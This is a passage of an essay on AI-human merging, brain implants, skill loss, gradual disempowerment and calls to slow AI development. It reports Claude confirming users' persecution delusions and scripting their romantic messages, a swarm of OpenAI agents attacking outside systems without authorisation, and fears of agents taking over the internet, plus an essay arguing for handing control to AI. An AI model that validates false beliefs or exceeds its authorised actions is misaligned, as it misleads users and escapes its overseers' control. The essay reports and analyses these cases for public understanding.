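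A transcript rarely shows what someone did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human rater's, but this is a lenient standard because the scale has only four levels.

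Severe potential for disempowerment most often involved distorted beliefs. This kind appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Rates also varied widely by subject. About 40 percent of the conversations were about software, where problems were rare, and this lowered the average. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 percent had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment.

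Some of the worst cases involved people who suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof. It seldom invented the story. Usually the user stated a belief, Claude endorsed it, and the user built on the endorsement. Other users asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word, and it supplied the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some sent such messages and immediately regretted it. The researchers, who paraphrased users to protect their privacy, give "it wasn't me" as a typical reaction.

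Most users who acted on false beliefs expressed no regret and still endorsed what they had done, but only because they had the facts wrong. So a person's endorsement of a choice is weak evidence of autonomy unless they would still endorse it after learning the truth.

Approval ratings are even weaker evidence. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had visibly adopted false beliefs. Training a chatbot on ratings can teach it to flatter, and these results suggest it might also make disempowerment worse. Sharma and colleagues checked this with a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. Picking the answers this model scored highest hardly changed the share of disempowering answers.

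The problem seems to have grown. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase. But the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

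Anthropic was studying its own product, so it had a motive to find little wrong with it. The results are not very flattering, however, and they probably understate actual harm, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always return to the chat to say so. The main gap is the lack of a comparison, since the same people might have taken equally bad advice from a friend or a horoscope.

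These findings are most relevant to Altman's suggestion that people could merge with AI by becoming close friends with a chatbot. Among conversations that could have disempowered the user, signs that this had happened were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Some users called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The attachment may not have caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may be more likely both to become attached and to follow bad advice. But they are also the people most likely to want a chatbot as a close friend.

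### Which skills people can afford to lose

Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still go where they like with GPS. The loss matters when the person needs the skill to judge the AI's advice or to stop using the AI.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, published in *PNAS* in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes one of the best experiments on this, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others used a version designed with teachers' help to give hints instead of answers, and a control group had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutoring version by 127 percent. Then everyone took an exam without AI. Pupils who had practised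 with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control group. Those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as the control group, despite their much higher practice scores.

Adults can lose out in a similar way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 percent for those without one. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Programmers who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write everything, but they had chosen to work that way and may simply have been keener to learn.

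Unlike pupils and programmers who are learning something new, experienced doctors have existing skills to lose. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied such doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. This 2025 study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload over the same months may explain the drop. If the AI caused it, a hospital that stopped using the AI would be worse off, at least for a while, than if it had never started.

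People can also stop using their own judgement while the AI is still there. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports concern about "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer instead of thinking for themselves. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested for this in experiments with 1,372 people, released in 2026. Participants could consult an AI while solving puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. The researchers had secretly set the AI to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback reduced this effect but did not remove it.

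On those figures, people would gain on average from any AI that was right more than about 38 percent of the time, since 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. Current models do much better than that on such puzzles, so someone who cares only about correct answers is better off deferring. But that person gives up a check on the AI's mistakes. This may be a small loss when the mistakes are random, but a serious one when they all lean the same way, for example towards products that the AI's maker sells.

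None of these experiments followed people for years, so they cannot show whether lost skills come back or whether people who grow up with chatbots would learn those skills at all. The Turkish result is the most encouraging because it shows that the design of an assistant can matter as much as whether people use one. Both chatbots ran on the same model, and only the one that gave away answers did harm.

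### What an implant could reveal or impose

An implant could collect information about its user without her typing anything. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University who has written a book on freedom of thought, told Forlini that a person's thoughts and feelings are the "last space of true privacy". She expects a world of "brain transparency" in which companies and governments could look into people's minds. For example, an implant that helped an employee type faster could also record when her attention wandered, and a two-way device might nudge her back to work. Farahany doubts that the public would accept punishment based on brain data, but people have tolerated much other monitoring at work.

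Privacy of thought matters to autonomy because people need to be able to consider an aim privately before they commit to it. An employee might imagine resigning and then decide against it. If she knew her manager could see the thought, she might try not to have it, and so never properly consider whether to stay. In Macmillan's *The Last Fortress*, an extract from Farahany's book, the bioethicist Marcello Ienca warns that advances in neural engineering could end the mind's long protection from outside control.

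Companies already collect brain data from people without implants. According to an article on 虎嗅网, employers and schools have used headbands that read the brain's electrical activity through the scalp to monitor attention, and police in Dubai have used a brainwave test to get a suspect to confess. The article also reports that the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group, examined 30 companies that sell such devices to consumers. All but one had unrestricted access to users' brain data, two-thirds could share it with others, and two had already sold some.

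Scalp recordings of brain activity are crude, and nobody can yet use a headband to read a stranger's plans. But a company that keeps the recordings can analyse them again in ten years with better software, when the user may have forgotten giving consent.

Putting information into the brain would be a more direct threat. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his team at Columbia University trained mice to lick a spout when they saw stripes moving up and down, and to stop when the stripes moved sideways. The team recorded which neurons responded to each pattern, then switched the screen off and used a laser to activate the same neurons. The mice licked as often, for as long and after the same delay as when they saw real stripes, so the team concluded that the mice could not tell the difference. Yuste says the researchers could control a mouse like a puppet, and that others will be able to do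 the same to people in the future.

"Tomorrow" is too soon, because the technique relies on altering the mouse's neurons to respond to light, which nobody is preparing to do in healthy people. The team also gave the mice a false perception rather than a new desire, since the animals had already learned what to do when they saw the stripes. Even so, a person with a false perception could not correct it by examining their aims more carefully, and could reason well and still do what somebody else had arranged.

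### The meal nobody ordered

Matt Angle of Paradromics imagines an implant that would order food for a hungry user, which is a gentler kind of intrusion. He told Forlini that research is moving "cognitively upstream from language", so an implant might recognise a desire before its user did. Angle expects this sooner than most people do, and Paradromics' *Platform* lists "direct AI integration" among its intended applications.

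Suppose a user called Maya is working late:

1. Her brain produces the signals that go with hunger.
2. The implant detects them.
3. Software predicts that she would like noodles.
4. An AI agent chooses a restaurant and a price.
5. The agent pays.
6. The noodles arrive, and Maya eats them.

Maya has not decided to order when the agent pays. Being hungry and liking noodles don't amount to a decision, since she may be fasting, saving money or waiting to eat with a friend. Even a perfect measurement of her hunger would not show what she would choose, because she has not chosen yet. By the time she can refuse, she has paid for the food and it is at her door.

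Angle could answer that Maya decided when she switched the service on. People authorise automatic payments for rent and electricity, and nobody thinks they lose control by doing so. This answer is good if she set the terms herself, such as weekday dinners under $15 and nothing during a fast, but poor if she accepted the default settings on the day she got the implant and has forgotten about them.

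A designer could give the decision back to her by putting a pause between the software's prediction and the agent's order. The system would suggest noodles for $14, wait for an answer, and order nothing if none came. Her answer should be a deliberate act, such as a spoken word or a tap. If the system treated a brief sign of enthusiasm in her brain activity as a yes, it would be relying on another signal she had not chosen to send.

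Even with a pause, Maya would probably soon start approving suggestions without thinking. This may not matter much for dinner, since three orders a week with one wrong guess in twenty would mean about eight unwanted meals a year. Sending even one resignation letter she didn't want to send would be far worse, so an agent should require more deliberate approval for actions that are harder to undo.

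Approving each order would also not protect Maya from being influenced by the suggestions. A delivery company might pay to have its offers appear whenever her hunger was strongest. She could agree to every one and still, over a year, spend and eat in ways she would reject if she saw the pattern. She would need to know why each suggestion appeared and who had paid for it, and be able to turn off the hunger detection without losing the rest of the implant.

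### Sharing control with a copilot

Researchers have already built a modest system that acts on its guess about what a user wants. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, described it in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). Participants wore electrodes on the scalp and tried to steer a cursor or a robotic arm. Because scalp signals are noisy, an AI "copilot" estimated where the person was trying to move the cursor or arm and helped them move it there.

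The copilot let a participant with paralysis hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times the unaided rate. The same participant used the robotic arm to move blocks to chosen places, helped by an AI that tracked the table through a camera. Without the copilot, the participant could not complete the arm task.

Some control clearly passed to the AI, but a hit rate can't measure how much. If the participant hit 10 targets alone and 39 with help, the copilot made the other 29 possible, but neither it nor the participant chose them, because the researchers set the target on each trial. The test therefore measured how well the person and the AI together carried out a goal they were given. To measure who was in charge, researchers could have users change their minds halfway to a target, or deliberately give the copilot a wrong guess, and then record how often the users got their way and how long it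 took.

The cursor user is in a better position than Maya because they can see the cursor drifting the wrong way and try to pull it back before anything has happened. The AI also learns more about what the user wants from each correction. This protection would weaken if the copilot became so strong that the user's signals had little effect.

### Independence restored, and taken away

For some people, an implant greatly increases autonomy. For the eight years before his operation, Noland Arbaugh depended on his family for nearly everything, and the cost of his care strained a household already short of money. "I just draw in resources," he told Vance, "and give nothing out." He wanted to send texts, shop, and play chess and video games by himself, and he liked the idea that his participation might one day help others. Surgery did not frighten him much, though he worried that his mother would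 suffer if it went wrong. Soon after getting the implant, he stayed up all night playing the strategy game *Civilization VI*.

In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first trial participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had moved beyond copying phrases chosen by researchers. She answered open-ended questions in her own words and spoke to her grandchildren in a live phone call. Her implant does nearly the opposite of the one Angle imagined, because it acts only after she has decided what to say.

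Merge Labs also says it wants to maximise human "agency". The cases of Arbaugh and the woman in Michigan show that this is a reasonable goal for an implant company, because both regained options they had lost. A healthy user can already text and talk, so an implant would add fewer options, with much the same privacy risks and the same dependence on its maker. In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Seth (2024) treats autonomy and privacy as central problems for implants of this kind.

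Arbaugh experienced this dependence early. In the weeks after his operation, most of the implant's threads pulled back from his brain tissue, and he lost much of his control over the cursor. Neuralink's engineers restored it by changing the software. He could not have fixed the device himself or taken it to another company.

Second Sight, an American company, sold retinal implants that gave more than 350 blind people a limited form of vision. It then ran into financial trouble and abandoned the technology. Users still had the implants in their eyes but could not get repairs or replacement parts, as Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022.

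Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an implant that recorded her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely, which gave her the confidence to go out and make plans. She came to feel that she and the device had become one. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, Leggett tried to buy the implant, but surgeons removed it against her wishes. Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook, who described her case in 2023, ask whether compelling a person to have such a device removed could violate their human rights.

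Control over an implant includes being free to keep it as well as to give it up. Leggett wanted to keep hers but lost it because NeuroVista ran out of money. If Clark and Chalmers are right that a device can become part of a person, she lost more than a piece of equipment. A company's bankruptcy could do more harm as a merge comes closer to what its promoters hope for.

### When society no longer needs people's choices

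A person could control every device they owned and still have less and less influence over the world. This is the concern behind gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over society as AI takes over the work and decisions that gave people that influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for it in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce things that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
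2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They vote and choose what to buy, and the systems also need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. As AI takes over the work, the systems need people less, and people lose much of their power to influence them.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
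5. Losses in one system spread to the others. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend its money on changing the law.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and they may even struggle to meet their basic needs.

The argument's most original claim is that being needed protects people more than they realise. Americans earn about 60 percent of national income by working, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so the economy largely has to serve them. Even a dictator needs human soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes and are often less accountable to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might become less accountable in the same way.

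People could lose control of their choices even if no AI seeks power and nobody makes a foolish decision. Each firm that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI may be acting sensibly, and a firm that holds back may go out of business. The obvious remedies can create new dependence. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people no longer have to rely on employers, but they depend on the state, which gains power over them.

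Merging seems to offer a way to keep control, since merged people would still be taking part. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people and keep up with the competition. But they also ask how to tell AI that adds to human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, and they leave this as an open research question. Sharma and colleagues note that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the winning teams are those in which the human goes along with the AI, then the human is there, as Licklider would have said, to help the machine, and the work may come to express the AI's values while a person still signs it.

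Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people hardly fight back in Kulveit and colleagues' account. In Jedlička's view, the account includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that could slow or reverse the trend, such as protest, regulation and a change in how people see AI. Jedlička borrows a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

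This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable, but it's less reassuring about how the struggle would end. Jedlička expects that social conflict over AI could itself cause the most serious disruption. People have often resisted by withholding something others needed, as strikers do, but a strike would lose much of its force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Resistance would therefore work best early, while employers and governments still depend on people, but the danger is also hardest to see then.

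*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI with the right aims might govern better, so refusing to hand over control to it could be a grave mistake. The essay also suggests that people could deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might be noticed too late to stop. In a version on another site, its author guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview for people choosing careers, also notes disagreement about how serious the problem is.

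One of the paper's authors answered a related objection in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, arguing that even if everyone had a loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. For example, if rival local governments in an arms race were each advised by an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The author is unsure which would happen and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Nobody has good evidence on that yet.

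Decisions can also improve while people's autonomy declines. Anderson and Rainie (2025), in *Being Human in 2035*, asked 301 technology experts how AI would change people over the following decade. The experts expected mostly negative effects on people's sense of agency, but more of them expected decision-making to improve than to get worse. These are opinions from a non-random sample, but the combination makes sense. A patient whose AI always picks the best treatment gets good medical decisions without having much say in them.

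Handing control to a trustworthy AI can be an autonomous choice, just as hiring a lawyer is. The choice is autonomous if people understand what they are handing over, have a real alternative and can change their minds. The last condition is the hardest to maintain. A city that let an AI run its hospitals for a year could take them back, because it would still employ people who knew how to run them. After thirty years those people would have retired, and the city might have trained nobody to replace them.

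## Is a merge unavoidable, and who decides?

Of the co-evolution between people and AI, Altman wrote in 2017, "This probably cannot be stopped." If he is right, it hardly matters whether people would choose a merge, and they can only prepare for one. The claim could mean any of these things:

1. Physics allows a merge, so someone will eventually achieve it.
2. Competition will push people into merging, even if most of them would rather not.
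3. The merge has already happened, or has gone too far to undo.

Altman's post relies on physics and on the claim that the merge has already begun. People in the AI industry usually give competition as the reason for building ever more capable AI, and that argument is the hardest to answer.

### Technologies that people held back

Altman argues that "scientific advancement eventually happens if the laws of physics do not prevent it". Human reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person, is a good test of this claim. Scottish researchers announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and a team in Shanghai reported two cloned monkeys in 2018, so physics doesn't seem to prevent it. But nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Dozens of countries ban cloning people, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration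 against it in 2005.

If Altman defends his claim by pointing out that he said "eventually", no amount of waiting could prove it wrong, and people can't use it to judge what they can prevent in their lifetimes.

A better reply is that cloning was easy to give up. The Shanghai team transferred 79 embryos to produce two healthy monkeys, a failure rate few parents would accept. Cloning people would also give a country no advantage over its neighbours, while having the best AI might give it a very large one.

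People also break bans. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. His case supports Altman to the extent that it shows one determined person can do what nearly everyone else has agreed not to do. But gene-edited babies did not become normal. Altman's sentence is about what someone will achieve, while the merge he hopes for would need most of humanity to take part. He also predicted in 2017 that brain-machine interfaces were "going to happen". So far, that has happened only for a few dozen people with severe disabilities.

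### Has it already happened?

People's reliance on phones and feeds, which Altman took as the start of the merge, doesn't show that they will go on to adopt implants or uploading, just as the popularity of spectacles didn't show that people would replace their eyes.

A habit can also spread to much of a population and then become less common. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 12 percent did in 2022. The decline took decades of taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free workplaces. Governments have begun to restrict some of Altman's examples too. Since December 2025, Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. Many teenagers will find ways around the rule, but the government's ability to pass it shows that people have some control over how these technologies are used.

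The remaining part of the argument is that reliance becomes hard to reverse. Someone who gives up a smartphone may lose access to their bank, their child's school and their shift rota, because other people have reorganised these services around phones. The difficulty comes from other people's choices, so this point belongs with the argument from competition.

### If rivals won't stop

Executives often say that if their company doesn't build superhuman AI, an adversary will. Wright objects that this "us-or-them" reasoning rests on an unstated assumption that superhuman AI must arrive. The assumption can be self-fulfilling, since each company races because it expects the others to race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be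 better off if both held back.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls AI a "glittering prize" worth trillions of dollars a year, so valuable that it is very difficult for civilization to restrain (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The essay also describes humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable".

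Eight months later he asked the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

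1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

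Amodei uses "pacing" to mean a slowdown rather than a halt. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that even an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

His rivals agreed within hours on September 12, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman followed with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that evening. Altman had been moving toward this position since July. After the attack, which he said had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, he told a podcast that companies might have to pace development to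 give society time "to harden", Axios reported.

Governments were less receptive. Donald Trump called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and said he was a sufficient guardrail himself, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Chinese state media described the proposal as an American containment strategy and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the call had been an election stunt or a bid to write their own regulations.

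On September 29 the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve AI. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei proposing to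 slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who advises stopping the car, changed the 50 to 85 after seeing the 14-day figure.

Häggström is right that 14 days is very little compared with the goal. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full two weeks, Anthropic would need 26 models to gain one year. With 90-day waits, it would need about four. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. Amodei calls the waiting period a small first step and an experiment. A company that waited three months alone might lose its lead.

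He admits that the same problem limits countries. American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, he writes, because projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise overtake them. If the lead were six months, they could give up six months in total, not six months every year. After that they would need an agreement with China. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on, shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be hardest. He compares the speed limit to treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent.

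The events of autumn 2026 are weak evidence against the claim that nobody can stop AI. The heads of the leading companies said publicly that development should go more slowly, which suggests they think people can control its pace, but they then slowed down only slightly. Amodei still holds, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he also writes that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. These views are consistent if he thinks AI is certain to arrive but people can still affect how soon. The speed matters a good deal for merging, because a slowdown would make joining AI less urgent.

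Karpf writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He argues that technologies go where the money is, and that regulation changes where the money is. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that other companies copy its good practices also encourages those companies to race. If companies create part of the pressure to race, they can't fairly cite all of it as a reason they have no choice.

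### Options besides merging and fading away

Altman's 2017 post offers two futures, a successful merge or a slow fade. Several people have described futures that are neither.

In a November 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI proposed "humanist superintelligence", which he defined as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wants systems built for particular problems and kept within limits, such as a medical AI that diagnoses better than any doctor. He rejects unbounded, highly autonomous systems and the idea of a race to general AI. In his proposal, people would stay as they are and direct the machines, and they would still get the cures and cheap energy that others expect from a less restricted AI.

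The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he argues that humanity should not build superhuman AI, at least until it knows how to control such systems, and should build tools instead. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, which could then replace people. AI with only one or two of these traits can still be a powerful tool. He wants governments to track the computing power that companies use, cap it at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one, and impose strict liability on developers of the riskiest systems.

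The present course could also continue more slowly. Amodei wants the same AI to arrive somewhat later. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced systems.

People who favour merging can reply that none of this would last. A company that kept its AI narrow, or made it wait for human approval, would lose to one that didn't. A cap on computing power would hold only until someone cheated or better methods let developers train the forbidden system with less of it. And enforcing a hard limit would mean policing software by force, as Dean Ball warned.

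Aguirre's best answer is that advanced AI depends on specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers, which makes the chips much easier to count than software. Better methods are a more serious problem for his proposal, because governments would have to keep lowering the cap as developers learned to get more capability from less computing power.

But the reply also applies to merging. The brain would be the slow part of a hybrid, so a firm of people with implants would lose to a firm that used only AI, just as a firm of unaided people would. Merged humans could keep their place only if something such as a law or an agreement between countries restrained unmerged AI. If such restraints are possible, they could protect ordinary humans too, and if they are impossible, there is little reason to expect that merging will be enough.

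The exception would be a merge that changed AI's goals, but Altman never explained how merging would do that. His two futures therefore leave out the options most people would probably prefer, and he doesn't show that those options are less stable than his own.

### When refusing costs a job

Competition among people could matter sooner than competition with AI. In an invented example, Ana and Ben do the same work, and each values the job at 100 points. A new implant makes its user faster. If only one of them has it, that person earns a bonus worth 10 points, and the other has a 50% chance of being dismissed, which cuts the value of the job to 50. If both have it, both keep their jobs and neither gets a bonus. Ana rather likes the idea of an implant, so she counts the surgery and loss of privacy as a loss of only 5 points, while Ben counts them as a loss of 20.

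| | Ben refuses | Ben accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana refuses** | Ana 100, Ben 100 | Ana 50, Ben 90 |
| **Ana accepts** | Ana 105, Ben 50 | Ana 95, Ben 80 |

As long as Ana has no implant, Ben refuses one, because 100 is better than 90. Ana does better with an implant whether or not Ben gets one, so she accepts. Ben must then choose between 50 without an implant and 80 with one, so he has the operation too. Nobody threatened him, and he signed the consent form himself. But Ana's choice removed the option he preferred, which was to keep his job as he was.

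Ana also ends up worse off, with 95 instead of 100, because she lost her bonus when Ben caught up. They could promise each other to refuse, but Ana would gain 5 by breaking the promise.

The pressure to get an implant would grow as more colleagues got one. If one worker in a hundred has an implant, the boss may see that person as unusually quick, but if ninety do, the boss will probably set deadlines to suit them, and the other ten will look slow. D. Scott Phoenix's prediction that people will eventually give in and get brain chips is therefore plausible, but only if implants come to help healthy workers, which they don't yet.

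The pressure is not always bad. If the implants also made each person's work 25 points more valuable, Ana would end with 120 and Ben with 105, and both would be better off than before. Reading may be an example. Employers gradually made it almost impossible to get by without learning to read, and few people wish they hadn't learned. The implant in the table is worse because most of its benefit comes from being ahead of someone else.

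A ban would put both back at 100. A law that protected people who refused could do the same while leaving Ana free to choose. Ben would refuse if his chance of dismissal were below 20 percent, because refusing would then be worth more to him than the 80 he gets by accepting. So the law wouldn't have to work perfectly, but it would have to cut his risk by more than half. That could be difficult, because an employer could truthfully say that Ben was slower than Ana without mentioning the implant.

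Something like this may already be happening with the mildest kind of merge. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* cites a Glassdoor survey in which the share of American employees with a favourable view of AI fell from 81 percent in 2019 to 43 percent. The essay quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who thinks AI becomes less popular at work the harder bosses push it. The survey can't show that pressure caused the fall, since workers may also fear for their jobs, but it suggests that many people who use AI at work would not have chosen to.

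### What people say when pollsters ask

In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about implanted brain chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Thirteen percent thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, 56 percent thought it would be a bad one, and 31 percent weren't sure. Seventy-eight percent said they would not want such an implant themselves.

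The same people were much more favourable to medical uses. Seventy-seven percent favoured implants that would help paralysed people move, and 64 percent favoured using them to treat mental decline in old age. Most Americans seem to distinguish between treating people and transforming them, much as Torres does.

In an earlier Pew survey of 4,726 American adults, from March 2016, 66 percent said they would not want a chip that improved their concentration and ability to process information. The wording differed, so the two surveys don't prove that opposition grew. Both also predate ChatGPT and Neuralink's first human user. Respondents were also stating their preferences in the abstract. Ben, for example, would have told a pollster that he didn't want an implant, but he would still have gotten one once Ana did.

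A 2026 Pew study cited in the Truthdig essay found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The essayist concludes that the public would probably vote to end the development of more powerful AI. That goes beyond the evidence, because people can worry about a technology and still want it. A more relevant survey of 2,000 American adults, released by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proved safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, so an independent poll with the same question would be useful.

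The essayist's complaint about consent is stronger. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. No such board exists, and nobody outside the company gained a vote. The essayist calls Altman's statement a lie, although he may have meant it and dropped the plan later. Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how people use AI. He also writes that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate, but this would help only if somebody had to act on what the public decided.

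### Rules for brain data

Lawmakers have been most active on neural data, meaning recordings of brain or nerve activity and what companies infer from them. Chile acted first, amending its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for reading brain signals, to delete the data it held on Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment.

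In the United States, Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data in April 2024, and California did the same that September. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. The laws differ in what they cover. Colorado's applies only when a company uses neural data, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so it might not cover a headband that only scores a worker's attention. Connecticut's covers data from the brain and spinal cord but not from the nerves in the arms, which a wristband can read. California's includes those nerves but excludes anything a company infers from other sources, such as how someone types.

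US Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission study how companies use neural data and recommend rules. It would not itself give users new rights over their neural data.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, which is wider in scope than the American laws. It advises against using neurotechnology on children and young people for non-medical purposes, warns employers against using it to monitor productivity, and calls for explicit consent. It also recommends that governments regulate products that could influence behaviour or encourage addiction. But a UNESCO recommendation isn't binding, so a worker whose employer ignores it has no legal case unless a national law imposes the same rule.

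Religious leaders can influence opinion without making law. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholic teaching regards the body as part of the person, which gives Catholics an obvious reason to reject the transhumanist hope of leaving the body behind by uploading, but no obvious reason to oppose an implant that lets a paralysed person speak.

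### What the rules leave out

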